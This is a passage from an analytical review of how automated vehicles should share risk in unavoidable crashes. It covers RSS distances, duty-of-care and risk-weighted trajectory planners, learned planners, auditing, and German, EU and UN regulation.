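or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Take two cars at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of half a second, and let *a*, *b* and *B* be 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs a gap of about 29 metres. If it had to allow for the front car stopping dead, it would need about 54.

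So the value of *B* is partly a judgement about what drivers may expect of each other, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set it. They prove that if every road user follows the rules, nobody collides. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) stresses that such proofs depend on everyone complying. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. The realistic aim is that the car never causes a crash, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists attributing liability among the model's uses.

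The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to swerve only if doing so would prevent the collision without breaching its obligations to everyone else. Otherwise, the car continues its ordinary response. In the invented crash, it would brake, and it would not be responsible for hitting the pedestrians if they stepped out too late for it to stop. RSS therefore determines who is to blame, but it has no way to compare braking with swerving into the wall or the cyclist when a crash is unavoidable.

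RSS distances are also a poor substitute for the duty-of-care envelope. They are longer than the law requires because they are meant to guarantee that no collision occurs. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a car with too large an envelope will reject swerves it could have made with reasonable care.

### Who is involved?

Hübner and White reach a similar rule through moral philosophy. They object to minimising harm without constraint, and compare it to John Harris's "survival lottery". In this imaginary scheme, a computer picks a healthy person at random whenever his organs could save two or more patients, and doctors kill him to get them. Everyone would be more likely to survive, so a self-interested person should vote for it, but most people find it appalling. Hübner and White argue that the scheme is wrong because it sacrifices someone who wasn't involved. They want cars to protect uninvolved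 people and minimise harm only among those already involved.

They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved. The first relies on Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them, and counts as uninvolved anyone who would be unaffected if the car took no action. The second relies on the strength of people's claims not to be hit. Someone sitting in a café has a stronger claim than people on the road because she may reasonably assume that she is safe there, hasn't chosen to enter traffic and gets no benefit from the car. For this version they draw on an early example of Thomson's, in which a trolley threatens five workmen who knew the danger and received extra pay for it. On the other track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a promise that it was safe. Thomson thought the mayor should not turn the trolley towards the picnicker, even to save five people.

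Hübner and White don't choose between the two versions, but a designer would have to, because the versions lead to different outcomes in the invented crash. If "no action" means braking in lane, the cyclist and the passenger are both uninvolved under the first version, so the car brakes. Under the second, all four people are involved because they have entered traffic, so the car minimises harm by hitting the wall.

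Neither version is quite right. The first suits a bystander. Hübner and White think the programmer is arguably closer to a bystander than to Foot's driver, but that is doubtful because her company put the car on the road. The second treats a lawful cyclist like someone who runs out against a red light, because both are in traffic. But a cyclist who accepts the ordinary risks of the road has not agreed to let cars steer at her to save other people. The proposal from Gerdes and his colleagues handles her case better because it protects anyone who is keeping to the rules, whether in a café or a cycle lane.

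### Braking by default

Hölzer defends a simpler rule, under which a car facing a crash brakes by default and doesn't swerve. He works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and says the views are his own. Braking in lane suits a carmaker because it never means driving a customer into a wall. Ford has the same interest in the proposal its staff helped to write. These interests are no reason to dismiss either argument, but they are a reason to ask whether the arguments would persuade someone without a commercial stake.

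His main argument is that the effects of a swerve are uncertain. To justify swerving, the car has to estimate how much danger the swerve would add, but other road users, including some the sensors haven't detected, may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit something else. A UN regulation on lane-keeping systems already sets conditions on evasive manoeuvres. He also argues that real dilemmas would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it is questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger.

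Uncertainty is a stronger reason to brake in lane when the car is likely to underestimate the danger of swerving. This can happen because its sensors have monitored the space it would swerve into less closely and may have missed someone there. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour braking, because the outcome of staying in the lane is also uncertain. If the car overestimates the harm from swerving as often as it underestimates it, the errors should roughly balance out across a fleet.

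Still, a car that never swerved would do less than the law requires of people. A California court held in 1959 that ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Hölzer would limit the car to braking only until engineers can manage the uncertainties, so his disagreement with Gerdes is narrow. Both would have the car brake if someone is in the next lane, but they differ on how sure it must be that the lane is empty before it swerves.

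### When nobody is at fault

Gerdes says that a car that always keeps its duties will crash only when somebody breaches a duty towards it, except in cases of mechanical failure, falling trees and sinkholes. Suppose a front tyre bursts and the car veers towards three people at a bus stop, and can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist. The planner can still follow its steps, because D'Amato and colleagues include the car's own failures among the causes of an imminent hazard. The three people become the hazard, and the car may not hit the cyclist to avoid them.

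The justification for the rule doesn't apply in this case. The people at the bus stop didn't create the conflict, and if anyone breached a duty it was the company or whoever looked after the tyre. The car owes the three people and the cyclist the same duty and can't keep it to all of them. Foot's driver is in the same position, and he should do the least injury he can. A designer who accepts Foot's reasoning would add an exception for emergencies that begin with the car itself. Someone could still defend the rule because it is predictable, but that is a different argument from the one Gerdes gives.

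Sometimes the person at fault for a crash isn't in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a car following another at a safe distance. The lead car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind has no room to stop. Its driver could reasonably assume that the lead driver was also keeping a safe distance. The lead driver failed to do so but has driven away unharmed. No rule can put the harm on that driver, so the following car has to brake and, if it is safe, swerve.

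### A child in the road

A four-year-old who runs out after a ball has physically created the conflict, but few people would say that she deserves to bear the risk. The law doesn't generally expect adult care from a child that young. The planner would still treat her exactly as it treats an adult who steps out carelessly. It would brake as hard as possible and cross an empty lane to miss her, but it wouldn't swerve into an oncoming car.

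Saying that a person "created" the conflict is misleading here, because the software responds to where people are, not whether they are to blame. This is practical, since sensors can't judge responsibility, but it means Gerdes can't use fault to explain why the child should bear the risk rather than the people in the oncoming car. He has to rely on the claim of the people in that car to be left out of the conflict.

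The duty of care can do more to protect the child before she appears than after. Under RSS, pedestrians have priority in a typical residential street, and a car has to allow for people hidden behind parked vehicles. But it may assume that they won't dart out faster than some reasonable speed. If regulators set that speed low, cars can drive faster past parked vehicles and will hit more children. If they set it high, cars will have to drive very slowly. Their choice may affect the child's safety more than any rule for what the car does in the last second.

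### Two people at fault

Suppose a cyclist runs a red light from the left just as a pedestrian steps out from the right, and the car can avoid only one of them. Both are imminent hazards. The principles require the car to avoid involving anyone else and to reduce the severity of the collision, but they don't determine which of the two it should hit.

Hübner and White's answer is to minimise harm among the people already involved. A designer could combine the two approaches by first ruling out any path that endangers someone new and then choosing the least harmful of the others. This would bring back the problems of comparing harms, including the cyclist's helmet, but only among people whose own movements had put them in danger. It would also ignore degrees of fault, which seems sensible because a car cannot tell a drunk person from someone who misread the light.

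### A slight risk to one person

The proposal is hardest to defend when a tiny breach would save many lives. Suppose three pedestrians step in front of a car, and each has a 50% chance of dying if it brakes in its lane. The car could miss them all by moving half a metre over the centre line, but it would then pass so close to an oncoming van that the van's driver would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A strict duty of care requires the car to stay in its lane, even though this means 1.5 expected deaths instead of 0.001.

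The best reply is that the duty requires reasonable care, which allows some risk. Every car that passes a van on a narrow road puts the van's driver at some risk. If the envelope is small enough, the car can move over without breaching it. D'Amato and colleagues recommend a modest envelope partly for this reason, but whoever sets its size still decides how much risk the van driver has to accept. The size depends on things like speed and the road surface, not on how many people a closer pass would save. Engineers could let the envelope shrink in emergencies, but that would mean trading one person's risk against another's, which Gerdes wanted to avoid. A low limit on the extra risk would still rule out swerving at the cyclist in the invented crash.

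Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should expose its own passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. The principles seem to allow this if the car hits nothing, for example when it brakes hard on a wet verge.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that existing traffic rules don't suit automated vehicles. They explore how cars might break these rules to reduce risk, such as by speeding or mounting the pavement. D'Amato and colleagues would allow cars to do either only to avoid an imminent collision. They want cars to obey the traffic code at all other times, so that the cars' behaviour changes when legislators change a rule.

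### Can a minor offence justify a risk of death?

Crossing against a red light usually carries a small fine, if the police enforce the law at all. In the hypothetical crash, it seems to expose each pedestrian to a 35% chance of dying, which would be grossly disproportionate as a penalty.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it protects people's settled expectations of one another and isn't a penalty. A cyclist who keeps to her lane and obeys the lights expects that strangers' mistakes won't cause a car to steer at her. The duty of care to the pedestrians still applies, so the car does everything it can to miss them, short of endangering someone else. It would do the same if a gust of wind had blown them into the road. If two lawful pedestrians were in its path and a man was jaywalking safely to one side, the car would not swerve into him to spare them, whereas it would if the rule were meant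 to punish offenders.

This answers the charge of punishment, but the pedestrians can still object that their deaths matter as much as anyone's and that braking leads to more deaths. They can add that expectations depend on the rules, because cyclists would come to expect cars to minimise harm if every car did so. The present rules may also suit some people better than others. Someone whose street has no crossing for half a mile will break them more often than someone who drives everywhere.

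The cyclist has a good answer to the first complaint. Under the duty-of-care rule, she can do a lot to protect herself by riding carefully, but if cars minimized expected deaths, her safety would depend on how many other people made mistakes near her. The passenger's answer is weaker. She too has done nothing wrong, but the car is on the road for her benefit, and she can choose not to use one that might hit a wall to save two people. So the duty of care is a stronger argument against swerving left than against swerving right.

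## How rules for sharing risk are written into driving software

Under the duty-of-care rule, a car may not endanger anyone else to avoid a person who stepped out in front of it, however many people that would save. Engineers can instead make fault one factor among several. The software gives each possible path a penalty based on fault, the number of people at risk and how the worst-off person would fare, and the car takes the path with the lowest penalty. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner of this kind at the Technical University of Munich and published its code.

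### From candidate paths to risks

The planner works through four steps, ten times a second:

1. Generate a set of smooth candidate paths for the next two seconds, and estimate the risk that each brings to every road user the sensors have detected.
2. Set aside paths that the car can't physically follow, that lead to a collision or that push risk above a fixed cap. If nothing is left, bring back the least bad group.
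3. Give each remaining path a cost for risk, slow progress and discomfort.
4. Start along the cheapest path, then begin again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To find the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is heading and how far off the prediction might be. The planner then calculates how likely the car is to hit that person at each moment. For each path, it keeps only the risk at the worst moment, because the risks from one moment to the next aren't independent.

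Harm depends mostly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's velocity. If a road user of mass *m*₁ and speed *v*₁ collides at an angle *α* with another of mass *m*₂ and speed *v*₂, the change for the first is

Δ*v* = [*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)] × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. Her velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

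*H* = 1 / [1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂)]

The values of *c* come from American crash records. The value of *c*₂ depends on where the impact occurs, and people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists, have their own set of values. *H* is the probability of an injury doctors would class as serious or worse.

Geisslinger and colleagues left age and sex out of the model, and didn't want to rank death against a lifelong disability. But their scale necessarily compares injuries, and it treats a broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury alike because both count as serious or worse. The crash records also made a blow to the driver's side look more harmful than the same blow to the other side, only because someone is more often sitting there. The researchers corrected this bias by making the two sides symmetrical.

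### Four principles in one formula

Let *R*ᵢ be the risk to person *i*, and *n* the number of people. The planner's cost for risk is

*aT* + *bE* + *cM*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that somebody has to choose, and

- *T* = [(1 − *r*₁)*R*₁ + … + (1 − *r*ₙ)*R*ₙ] / *n*, the average risk after a discount *r*ᵢ for each person's responsibility;
- *E* is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over all pairs;
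- *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power that brings it into the same range as the other terms.

This formula follows Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which corrects a misprint in the earlier paper. The thesis subtracts responsibility as a separate term, which is equivalent. *T* represents harm minimisation, *E* equality and *M* a version of maximin.

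The discount is at least 0 and less than 1. To set it, the planner works out where each road user could go without breaking the traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user is responsible for it and her risk counts for less. The risk to people in motor vehicles is always discounted slightly, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. In the invented crash, the risk to the pedestrians who stepped out against a red light would still count, but less than the cyclist's, by an amount that Geisslinger and colleagues leave open.

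Geisslinger points out that this calculation can go wrong when the sensors miss something. Suppose a van swerves to avoid a motorcyclist whom the driverless car can't detect. The van seems to have left its lawful path for no reason, so the planner gives less weight to the van driver's risk, even though he did the right thing.

The equality term has a stranger effect. Suppose the car could move closer to the person who is in least danger, without making anyone else safer. This raises the average risk, but it also narrows the gaps between people. For each unit of extra risk, the cost changes by

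[*a*(1 − *r*) − 2*b*] / *n*

With equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used to test their planner, this is always negative, so the formula favors paths that endanger someone for nobody's benefit. The thesis gives equality a much smaller weight, which removes the problem for people who have done nothing wrong, but not for anyone whose discount exceeds about 0.55. The researchers designed the discount so that the planner would never raise an offender's risk without benefiting someone, but this safeguard works only for *T*. Such choices may seldom arise, because moving closer to someone usually endangers the car too. A designer could rule them out by first discarding any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

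### What the cap does

If every path exceeds the cap on risk, the planner ignores progress and comfort and chooses the path that scores best on risk. Every option in the invented crash is far above any plausible cap, so the cap can't help to choose between them, but it can make such a crash less likely. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car is behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a cap, the car overtakes because following the scooter would delay it so much, but with a cap of one in ten million it stays behind.

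A stricter cap on risk can increase total harm. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, total harm fell from 15.2 without a cap to 12.0 with a cap of 1 in 100,000, but rose to 12.7 when Geisslinger tightened the cap to 1 in a million. He attributes the increase to the simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths and will run into a car that slows down or stops. Real drivers would usually brake, but a car that accepted no risk at all still couldn't drive.

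### The weights decide

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the journal that had published the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

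Geisslinger concludes that no principle for sharing risk is acceptable alone and that a planner should combine them. Suppose one path gives a single person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, scored as 1, while another gives two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6. Total risk is lower on the first path (0.5 against 0.6), but the second is better under the equality and maximin principles. Equality alone can also rank certain disaster for two people above a slight risk for one of them.

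Combining the principles prevents any one of them from being taken to an absurd extreme, but it doesn't settle the conflict between them, because the result depends on the weights. A simplified version of the formula shows this for the invented crash. It counts each death as a harm of 1, leaves out responsibility, and adds together the total risk, the differences in risk between all pairs of people, and the highest individual risk.

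| Action | Total risk | Sum of differences | Highest risk | Cost with equal weights | Cost with double weight on total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brake in lane | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 2.45 | 3.15 |
| Swerve left | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| Swerve right | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

With equal weights, the car brakes and the pedestrians bear the risk. If the weight on total risk rises above 1.25 times the others, the car hits the wall instead and the passenger bears the risk. No set of positive weights sends the car into the cyclist, because hitting the wall scores better than hitting the cyclist on all three measures.

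The effect of equal weights depends on the units, so they may not be neutral. The published formula uses averages instead of sums, and its maximin term uses the worst possible harm instead of the highest risk. That harm is death whichever way the car goes, so the term is the same for both options and can be left out. With equal weights, braking then scores 0.41 and hitting the wall 0.38, where lower is better, so the car hits the wall. If the planner also discounts the pedestrians' risk because they crossed on red, it goes back to braking once the discount exceeds about 0.19. The passenger's safety would therefore depend on a number that the researchers left for others to choose.

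### Where the weights could come from

Geisslinger tried to find the weights with an online survey. Each of its nine questions gave the probability and severity of harm to two people under each of two options. The questions left out the details of driving, and participants didn't know which person they might be. Every answer rules out some combinations of weights. For example, someone who accepts a higher total risk to protect the worst-off person can't be putting nearly all the weight on the total.

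After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, 247 remained. On average, their answers gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. For about 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected if people answered at random. This is good evidence that people's judgements about sharing risk have some structure, but the survey does little to support any particular weights, because four in five participants were men, most were German and their answers varied widely. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

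### What the simulations found

The simulations tested the planners in 2,000 traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and some built to be dangerous. The table gives the total harm from the crashes that occurred, on the planner's scale, where 1 is the most that one person can suffer. Pedestrians and cyclists also count toward the figure for people outside the car.

| What the planner minimised | Driverless car | People outside it | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
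|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No measure of risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with the survey's weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

The biggest gain came from considering risk at all, which cut total harm by nearly half even when the planner counted only the car's own risk. Switching from that formula to the combined one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, and raised the harm to the car by about 6%. Geisslinger notes that the paths usually looked almost the same, so a regulator watching a single drive would probably not notice which formula the car used.

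The case for combining principles is much weaker. Compared with minimising total risk alone, the combined formula reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 units but increased total harm by 0.31. Differences that small could come from one or two crashes. Minimising the worst possible harm did almost as badly as ignoring risk, because a planner that disregards probability will choose a likely injury over a very unlikely death. Yet the survey gave this principle about a third of the weight. Leben's algorithm compares chances of survival, so the principle's poor result doesn't count against it.

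The simulations couldn't test the discount for responsibility, because the other road users never reacted to the car. The scenes were also far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. The only uncertainty the simulations included was prediction error, so they left out the chance that the sensors would fail to detect someone.

Speed is another obstacle. Geisslinger's prototype needs about 2.7 milliseconds per candidate path on one core of a laptop, so a hundred paths would take longer than two cycles. Better software and hardware should fix this. Nearly all of the extra time is spent estimating the risks rather than applying the ethical formula.

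### Whose estimate of the risk?

The Munich planner treats the car's own estimate of uncertainty as right for everybody. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues, questions this. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict the car's path exactly and rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver does not know the car is there and may be about to change lanes.

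Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate two risks for each pair of road users. The first is based on the car's uncertainty about the other person's movements, and the second on that person's likely uncertainty about the car's movements. An "egoistic" planner minimises the first risk, an "altruistic" planner minimises the second, and a "collective" planner minimises the average of the two. In one simulation, a car with the collective planner joins a line of traffic. It speeds up into a narrow gap when the other drivers can easily predict its path, and waits for a larger gap when they can't.

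They ran 683 scenarios, four-fifths of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% but hardly slowed it down. This looks like a good trade, and people may be willing to make it. Krügel found that participants in an experiment would accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, although surveys about certain death suggest that people want their own car to protect them first.

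The percentages describe risks estimated by the software, not injuries. A planner built to reduce those estimates can be expected to score well on them. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because there are still hardly any good models of what other people expect a car to do.

### Training a planner to stay within a limit

Engineers can also train a network to drive and have it learn the trade-offs. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Roff described. The network picks a target speed and position across the road, and ordinary control software takes the car there. Training rewards the network for driving well and separately penalizes it for the danger to everyone. Like the Munich planner's, this penalty combines the probability of a collision with its harm.

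Training looks for the policy *π* with the highest expected reward *J*(*π*) whose expected cost *D*(*π*) stays within a limit *η*. It does this by solving

max over *π*, min over *λ* ≥ 0, of *J*(*π*) − *λ*[*D*(*π*) − *η*]

Here *λ* acts as a penalty that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training replays them more often than they occur. Li and Okhrin report that their planner reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with and still drove well.

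But the limit applies to an average over many situations. Suppose it is 0.001 per trip and the invented crash happens once in a million trips. A network that always swerved into the cyclist would raise that average by only 0.0000006, so it could treat her very unfairly and stay far below the limit. Replaying dangerous moments helps the network learn from them but doesn't tighten the limit. A designer who wants to protect the cyclist in that crash needs a rule that applies to each decision.

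### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tested whether a trained network would follow a stated rule to hit the fewest pedestrians. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a crash, and the network had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Swerving left was correct in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

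The network didn't see these answers in the main version of the experiment. Instead, two people without training in ethics looked at pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each outcome a score *S* so that the probability of a person preferring A to B was

1 / (1 + exp[−(*S*ᴀ − *S*ʙ)])

The driving network then trained mainly on those scores. It followed the rule in 17 of the 40 scenarios held back for testing, or 42.5%. When the researchers removed the human ratings and rewarded the network directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

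Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the network learned ethics as people practise it, because the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering at someone. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The trained network often swerved right but never left, and a dislike of steering at people doesn't obviously explain the difference. The researchers also found that the reward model had fitted noise in the ratings, so at least part of the failure looks like a training fault. There were also only two raters, which is too few to show what people in general prefer.

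The experiment is still a useful warning that a company could announce that its cars minimise casualties, train them on people's judgements and end up with cars that do something else. Even the better version broke the rule in about one case in ten. In a written planner, an engineer can find the weight on total risk and change it. A trained network has no such number. Its behaviour comes from millions of connections that all changed together during training, so the stated rule only describes what the designers wanted.

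### Language models on Moral Machine cases

Researchers have also tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, on crash dilemmas. Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave written versions of the Moral Machine's cases to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like the human respondents, the models generally favoured people over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in other ways. Where people had only a mild preference, the models tended to apply it as a nearly fixed rule. Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in more than a hundred languages and found that models matched human preferences more closely in some languages than in others.

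Newer models have replaced all four that Takemoto tested, and may answer differently. More importantly, the tested models were responding to short stories in which they were told who everyone was and that they would die. These answers don't show how a car would move if its planner contained a similar network, since the planner would receive sensor data and have to produce a path. The facts of a crash are the same in any language, so the variation between languages is a reason not to take a model's stated principle as proof of what it will do.

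### How to audit a rule

Geisslinger suggests two ways to check whether a car's software meets ethical requirements. Companies could disclose how it makes decisions, or regulators could test it in chosen scenarios.

Disclosure suits planners with a written formula. If the car stores its candidate paths and their scores, an investigator can check after a crash whether it applied the published weights, and can see whom the other paths would have endangered, which Waymo's crash tables don't show. Companies that object to publishing their code because it would reveal trade secrets could publish only the weights. With a trained network, a regulator could predict little about the car's behavior even from the complete code and all the network's internal values, and so has to rely mainly on tests.

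Tests are most informative when rival rules disagree. In some of Geisslinger's scenarios, the paths chosen under different principles were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. An auditor can also change one fact at a time. Removing one pedestrian from the invented crash should change what a car does if it minimises expected deaths, but not if it follows the duty-of-care rule. If giving the cyclist a helmet makes the car swerve towards her, its software is using a fact that the company may have promised to ignore.

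If a network passes 40 out of 40 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 7%. An auditor needs about 3,000 passes without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Even then, the result holds only for crashes like the ones tested. The auditor would have to repeat the tests after each round of training, since training that corrects one decision can change others.

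Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging planned paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people concerned, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. Hölzer argues that testing learned systems requires "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior", and that nobody has found one. The lack of a definition is a serious obstacle to certifying a car as ethical, but a regulator can still make each company state its rule and then test whether its cars follow it.

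## What the law requires when a crash cannot be avoided

Before a regulator can test whether cars follow the company's stated rule, somebody must decide which rules are legal. Germany was the first country to try, and in 2016 its government set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Commission published its rules in 2017, and parliament wrote some of them into law in 2021.

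### The German Ethics Commission

One of the Commission's less controversial rules places human life above animals and property. If a car can miss a person only by hitting a dog or a parked van, it should hit the dog or the van. Rule 9 covers the harder cases, where every option endangers a person, and it has four parts:

- Software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
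- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting is hard to reconcile with permission to reduce the number of injuries, because a car that injures as few people as possible will sometimes hit one person to spare two. The members could not agree on an explanation, and their report gives arguments for both sides. It cites the Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. But it also includes an ex ante argument much like Harsanyi's. Programmers don't know who the victims will be, and a program that lowers every road user's risk equally was in the interest even of those it later harms.

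The report then supports the ban, calling the individual "sacrosanct", but goes on to suggest that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in imminent danger. Kohler's motorist, who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit, faces that situation.

In the invented crash, the cyclist has the best claim to be uninvolved, so the car is probably not allowed to swerve left. Reducing the number of injuries favours hitting the wall, but the passenger could rely on the Commission's view that nobody may be obliged to sacrifice herself for others. The rules don't settle whether the car should brake or hit the wall.

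Rule 8 concedes that genuine dilemmas will occur. They depend on the particular situation, so the Commission thought that nobody could clearly standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It drew on German criminal law, which separates whether an act was unlawful from whether the person who did it was culpable. In 1951 the jurist Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who sees a runaway freight car heading for a crowded passenger train and diverts it to a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. A court reaches such a verdict afterwards, about one person who acted under pressure, and the Commission denied that programmers could turn it into a general instruction.

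That is a good reason not to copy the verdicts of criminal courts into software. Someone still has to choose a rule, though, because the car will do something in any case.

### What the 2021 Act kept and dropped

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect in July 2021, requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must consider how important each interest is and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger someone's life, it may not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics.

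Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people, and it did not require cars to protect the larger group. In June 2022, a government decree added that a car may not rank the protection of people outside it below that of its occupants. The decree added this in response to Christoph von Hugo's remark that Mercedes would put its occupants first.

The table applies these provisions to the invented crash.

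| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Avoid and reduce harm | Favours the wall if harm means expected deaths, and braking if it means the highest individual risk |
| Give human life priority | None, because every option endangers a person |
| No weighting by personal characteristics | Excludes facts such as the cyclist's age, but doesn't select an action |
| People outside not ranked below occupants | Forbids braking just to protect the passenger, but not braking for some other reason |

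So the Act doesn't settle which option the car must choose. One company could build a car that brakes and another a car that hits the wall, and each could argue that it had complied. The Act doesn't expressly forbid swerving at the cyclist either, but a company would struggle to defend that as reducing harm, because hitting the wall carries fewer expected deaths and a lower maximum risk to any one person. The Act also wouldn't settle a choice between hitting five people ahead and one to the side.

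The decree is also hard to enforce in this crash, because a car programmed to put its passenger first would brake, and so would a car programmed to brake by default. An inspector could tell them apart by testing a case in which staying in lane would take the car under a lorry, while swerving would save its passenger but hit two pedestrians. The passenger-first car would swerve, and the other would brake in its lane.

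### Is a risk of death the same as a killing?

Most German legal scholars think the constitution forbids offsetting lives against one another, because it declares human dignity inviolable. If they are right, harm minimisation might be illegal even though the Act doesn't ban it.

But the hijacked aircraft is a poor model for a car crash. Shooting down an airliner is certain to kill the passengers, whereas hitting the wall in the invented crash gives one person an even chance of survival. The European Court of Human Rights has treated that difference as important. In *Finogenov*, it accepted Russian forces' decision to end a siege by pumping a potentially lethal gas into a Moscow theatre, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving.

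The comparison gives harm minimisation only limited support, because the gas was meant to save the same hostages it endangered, while the car would endanger its passenger to save the pedestrians. Across a fleet, some passengers would almost certainly die, even though each faces only a chance of death. Unlike Germany's constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights does not expressly guarantee dignity, and its right to life also obliges states to protect people from foreseeable dangers, including those of traffic. The Convention seems neither to require nor to forbid harm minimisation, but only a ruling from the Court could settle this.

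The European Union has also avoided the question of numbers. In 2020 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission declined to propose a solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes the German rules on personal characteristics and on people outside the car. It also requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. In the invented crash, this gives some support to hitting the wall, since only the passenger has a car around her. Vulnerability has to depend on the type of road user, though, because software that treated an eighty-year-old cyclist as more vulnerable than a young one would be weighing people by age.

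### When a car may swerve

UN Regulation 157 is more specific about what a car may do. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves but need a person ready to take over on request. Engineers call this Level 3 automation. At Level 4, the car no longer depends on a person to step in. According to Hölzer, the regulation allows a car to swerve away from an imminent collision on three conditions:

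1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
2. The car will not hit another vehicle or road user in its predicted path.
3. No vehicle in the lane it enters will have to slow down unmanageably.

Under this regulation, the car in the invented crash could not swerve left, because it would hit the cyclist. The wall on the right is neither a vehicle nor a road user, and nobody is driving behind the car on that side, so the car could swerve right if that were as safe as braking. This condition can naturally be read in two ways. If swerving has to be as safe for the occupants and for other road users separately, the car could not swerve right, because hitting the wall raises the passenger's risk of death from zero to 0.50. If everyone's safety counts together, it could, because swerving right leads to 0.50 expected deaths and braking to 0.70.

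Hölzer thinks this regulation and the German Act both aim to minimise harm. He argues that both allow a car to swerve only if it can foresee the result well enough, and that this supports braking by default. He is right about foresight, but the regulation and the Act can still conflict. Under Regulation 157, a car may not hit a cyclist to avoid five pedestrians, even if the cyclist would probably escape with bruises and the pedestrians would probably die. The Act contains no such limit. The regulation is therefore closer than the Act to Gerdes's duty of care, which forbids a car to bring anyone new into the conflict.

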